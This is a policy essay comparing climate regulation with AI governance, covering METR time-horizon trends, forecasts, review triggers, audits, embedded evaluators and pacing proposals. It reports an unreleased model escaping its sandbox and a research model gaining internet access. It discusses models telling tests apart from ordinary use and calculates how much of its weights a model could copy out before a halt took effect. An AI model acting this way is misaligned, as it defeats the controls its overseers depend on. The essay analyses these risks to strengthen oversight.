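Carbon dioxide builds up slowly. People have emitted roughly 2,600 billion tonnes since 1850, and this year's 43.3 billion adds less than 2% to that. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, a full year of the world's CO2 causes warming of:

43.3 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.02°C

Later cuts can also make up for a missed one. Suppose the steelmaker that emits 10 million tonnes a year plans to cut 1 million tonnes every year, but its first new furnace arrives late, so it cuts nothing in year 1.

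| Year | Planned emissions (million tonnes) | Emissions after a missed year (million tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 35 |

Cutting an extra half a million tonnes in each of years 3 and 4 brings the company to the same total emissions and practically the same warming. If it never caught up, the extra million tonnes would warm the planet by less than a millionth of a degree. A supervisor who first hears of the delay at the end of year 1 still has plenty of time to ask for the extra cuts.

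The equipment also changes slowly. A blast furnace typically runs for 15 to 20 years between major rebuilds, so the most important decisions are rare and the company can anticipate them.

### How fast are time horizons growing?

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which the evaluator METR introduced in 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

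For example, if a model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, its time horizon is two hours. The two hours describe the task's difficulty, measured by how long it would take a person. The model usually finishes several times faster.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Between one yearly plan and the next, there would be:

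12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold rise

Between one five-year target and the next, there would be:

60 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 17 doublings, or a rise of about 100,000 times

A company that wrote its plan for a model with a 27-hour horizon would therefore review it a year later, when the horizon was 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. After five years the horizon would be 2.7 million hours, more than a thousand years of one person's work. These figures assume that the trend continues unchanged, so they are not a forecast. Task length, like other measures of capability, does not measure risk.

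The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at about 131 days for models since 2023 and about 197 days over the whole period since 2019.

| Doubling time | Rise in one year | Rise in five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| 4.3 months (models since 2023) | 7 times | 16,000 times |
| 6.5 months (models since 2019) | 3.6 times | 600 times |

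Even at the slowest of these rates, by the time a company did its yearly review, models would be able to do tasks more than three times as long as when the plan was written.

### How reliable is the trend?

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. If the November estimate is equally robust, the yearly rise is between 8 and 13 times.

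Long tasks are especially hard to calibrate. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

Equal multiples also do not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability has no scale like degrees Celsius, on which each unit represents the same amount.

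The most important limit is that METR's longest-running results come from tasks with answers that a computer can check. The November update added a few tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The newest models came closer than those of a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

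Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. In the companies' data, the length of task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate was around 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The chart-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the chart implied.

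This is good evidence that a tenfold longer horizon does not make a model ten times as useful in an office. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can check at once whether a break-in has worked, much as METR's software checks a task. Progress on checkable tasks may be the more relevant measure for that kind of misuse.

### Forecasts decades apart

Forecasters disagree by more than 20 years about when the next advances in AI will come. The nonprofit AI Futures Project expects some of the fastest progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict that in 2027 AI will probably become good enough for a company to prefer it to all its human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down.

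The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) expected to wait much longer for a broader milestone, AI that beats nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before the evidence that persuaded Lifland and colleagues.

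That evidence was a METR investigation at Anthropic. Its main finding, reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, the speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's report had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model.

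Forecasts for a single year can be wrong in both directions. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released in February had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought the guess was much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But METR's November figure of 27 hours, from a different set of tasks, is close to the original guess.

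Legislators who set a fixed timetable for reviews have to rely on one of these forecasts. If new AI abilities trigger the reviews instead, developers face many reviews when progress is fast and few when it is slow, and legislators do not have to decide whether the 2027 or the 2050 forecast is right.

### Is the climate really more forgiving?

Climate change can be abrupt. At the end of the last ice age, Greenland warmed by around 10°C within decades, and scientists worry that further warming could destabilise ice sheets or disrupt Atlantic currents. The damage also lasts, because temperatures stay roughly level for centuries after people stop emitting CO2.

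Some AI risks are easier to undo than carbon emissions. A steelmaker can't take back last year's emissions by closing a furnace, but a developer that finds an unreleased model is dangerous can switch it off, and if nothing has escaped, no danger from that model remains. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, anyone can keep a copy, so a review the following month is too late.

Surprises also affect the two kinds of plan differently. If scientists discovered an ice sheet was less stable than they thought, the steelmaker would need to cut its emissions faster, but electric furnaces and hydrogen would still be the right measures. If a developer discovered its new model could distinguish tests from ordinary use, the tests in its plan might no longer work. Frequent reviews are therefore more valuable for AI, even though both problems could change abruptly.

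### Slow laws

Legislation is slow in both fields. The European Commission proposed the climate duty in February 2022. The EU adopted it in 2024 and repealed it in 2026. The 28 months between proposal and adoption would cover nearly eight doublings at the current rate.

The EU's AI Act had a similar problem. The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no special duties for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during negotiations, after these models had become much more important. California passed its law more quickly, within 2025, but the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

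A slow legislature can still pass a useful law if the details that go out of date are somewhere else.

### What should trigger an update?

Some AI rules already combine regular deadlines with deadlines triggered by specific events. California requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year, publish a report whenever they release a new frontier model, and normally send the state a summary every three months of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The EU's Code of Practice calls for an updated report on a developer's most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines the developer's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.

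A plan update tied to a model's release would come late, because developers use their strongest models internally first. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when the chart includes internal models as well as public ones. A law could require an update before staff first use a new model, and another before the developer gives it internet access or lets it work for days unsupervised.

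The trigger must also catch gradual change. Suppose a law requires a full review when a developer has doubled the computing power that went into a model. If the law compares each version only with the one before, a developer could make five updates of 15% each without a review. Together they add up to a doubling:

1.15⁵ ≈ 2.0

The comparison should therefore go back to the last version that had a full review. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but it can be used to trigger a review. A second trigger should depend on what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended test network. OpenAI has proposed safety checks at successive thresholds, measured partly by perplexity (a score for how well a model predicts text). The proposal does not set the exact thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

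Outside evaluations also take time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a normal time-horizon measurement, including checks for cheating. A law that required a full review after every small update would leave evaluators with a permanent backlog, so minor changes should need only a quick check.

### Incident reports and yearly audits

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. A regulator overseeing a steelmaker's emissions has little use for a three-day deadline, because an extra tonne has the same effect on the climate whether or not it is reported this week. But an attack that gets past one AI developer's safeguards may work on a competitor's model the same day, and a quick report lets the government warn other developers.

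Neither deadline helps if the developer doesn't notice the incident. In the earlier example, if the staff who check the traffic leaving a building missed a transfer, neither deadline would start to run. The law should therefore also require monitoring that can detect incidents.

Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. Between audits, a developer may replace the model the auditor examined, perhaps more than once. An auditor can still check whether the developer followed its own procedures for every model that year, just as financial auditors check transactions long after they happen. But a yearly audit is a poor way to decide whether the current model is safe to use.

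### Evaluators inside companies

A company could avoid waiting for the next audit by having outside evaluators work inside it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six METR staff access similar to employees' and compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups of assessors, including METR. The groups can publish independently but may have to remove confidential information or accept a delay.

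During METR's investigation at Anthropic, the evaluators saw training data and results for unreleased models and interviewed staff, so they could measure a speed-up that outsiders could only guess at. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced the evaluators' conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz thinks the company deserves credit for allowing the investigation at all, while Naam calls the redactions irresponsible.

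Both views are fair, and a law could meet much of Naam's objection by giving the regulator the full text and the public a redacted version. The comparison with bank examiners is also imperfect, because examiners work for the government, which can order a bank to change what it does, while METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation. A company that could end the arrangement after a bad report would have some influence over its evaluators, even if it never used that power.

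### What do OpenAI's pauses show?

OpenAI interrupted its work twice in 2026, neither time because of a yearly review. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the company's concern to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox.

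From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, this time because a research model had gained limited internet access. Afterwards it cut frontier training off from the live internet. It also built a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

A model copying its weights over a connection that carries 100 gigabytes an hour could send about 1 gigabyte in 35 seconds, a small part of a 1,000-gigabyte file. If staff took six hours to notice and another hour to find someone with the authority to stop it, it could send 700 gigabytes. A fast halt system therefore helps little if the monitoring or the chain of command is slow. A plan should name someone on duty at every hour who can stop a job without asking permission.

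The pauses show that a frontier developer can stop work at short notice and survive. They were voluntary, and OpenAI decided when to stop and when it was safe to restart. A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals, which helps explain why Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a joint pause with other developers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that agreement might be difficult to reach.

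### Amodei's plan to slow down

A government can also slow development to give safety work time to catch up. Amodei (2026) called for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. If progress were half as fast, time horizons would double every 7.2 months and grow threefold over the year a plan covers, instead of tenfold.

In November Amodei said a law should require frontier developers to assess their risks, let outsiders test their models, and accept evaluators inside the company. It should also let the government block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause, but he would make a developer with a much stronger model wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

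The waiting period targets the point where AI progress could speed itself up. It sets a developer back by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the older model. If a new model would let them work twice as fast, then in a 75-day wait they would still do what would have taken about 37 days with the new one, and so lose about 38 days.

Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of 14 days before a new frontier model works on improving the next, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Fourteen days may be just enough for one ordinary METR evaluation, but would leave no time to fix a problem and test again. Sixty days would leave that time, which is a practical argument for the longer period.

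### Is it regulatory capture?

Critics suspect that such rules would protect the companies that propose them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the industry it covers rather than the public, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

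The suspicion is reasonable, because fixed costs hurt small companies most. If evaluators and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. A leading company could also lobby for tests that its own models pass.

Other parts of the plan would mainly constrain the leading developers. A wait before using a much stronger model most disadvantages the developer that has one and gives its competitors time to catch up. The government's power to block training would apply to Anthropic too. Whether the plan leads to regulatory capture depends largely on who writes the tests and who decides that a developer has passed. If a public body does both, and pays for evaluations at small companies, Anthropic's motives matter much less.

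### What has to change quickly?

Technical rules for AI can go out of date quickly. METR released an expanded set of test tasks in January 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, already calls that set nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. A law that used those tasks as its test would soon have been obsolete.

The answer to who can stop a training run does not go out of date in this way, because it should be the same whether the model's time horizon is one hour or 270 hours. A law could therefore divide the work as follows, although this division is an inference from the evidence above and no existing law follows it exactly.

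| Who sets it | What it covers | When it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The legislature | Who decides whether a model may proceed, who may stop work, and who must hear about an incident | Rarely |
| The regulator | Tests, risk limits and the triggers for a review | Within weeks, when evidence shows they no longer work |
| The developer | The safeguards for each model | Before each major step, and after any serious incident |

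The EU already does something like this with its compute threshold, which the Commission can change without passing a new act. California's technology department can only recommend new definitions each year, and the legislature then has to vote on them.

A developer that can change its plan quickly can also weaken it quickly. Under commercial pressure, it could loosen a limit a week before its model would have exceeded it. California lets a developer change its framework first and publish the new version, with its reasons, up to 30 days later. A safer rule would let developers tighten safeguards immediately, so that they could respond to new dangers, but require them to justify any loosening to the regulator and get its agreement first.
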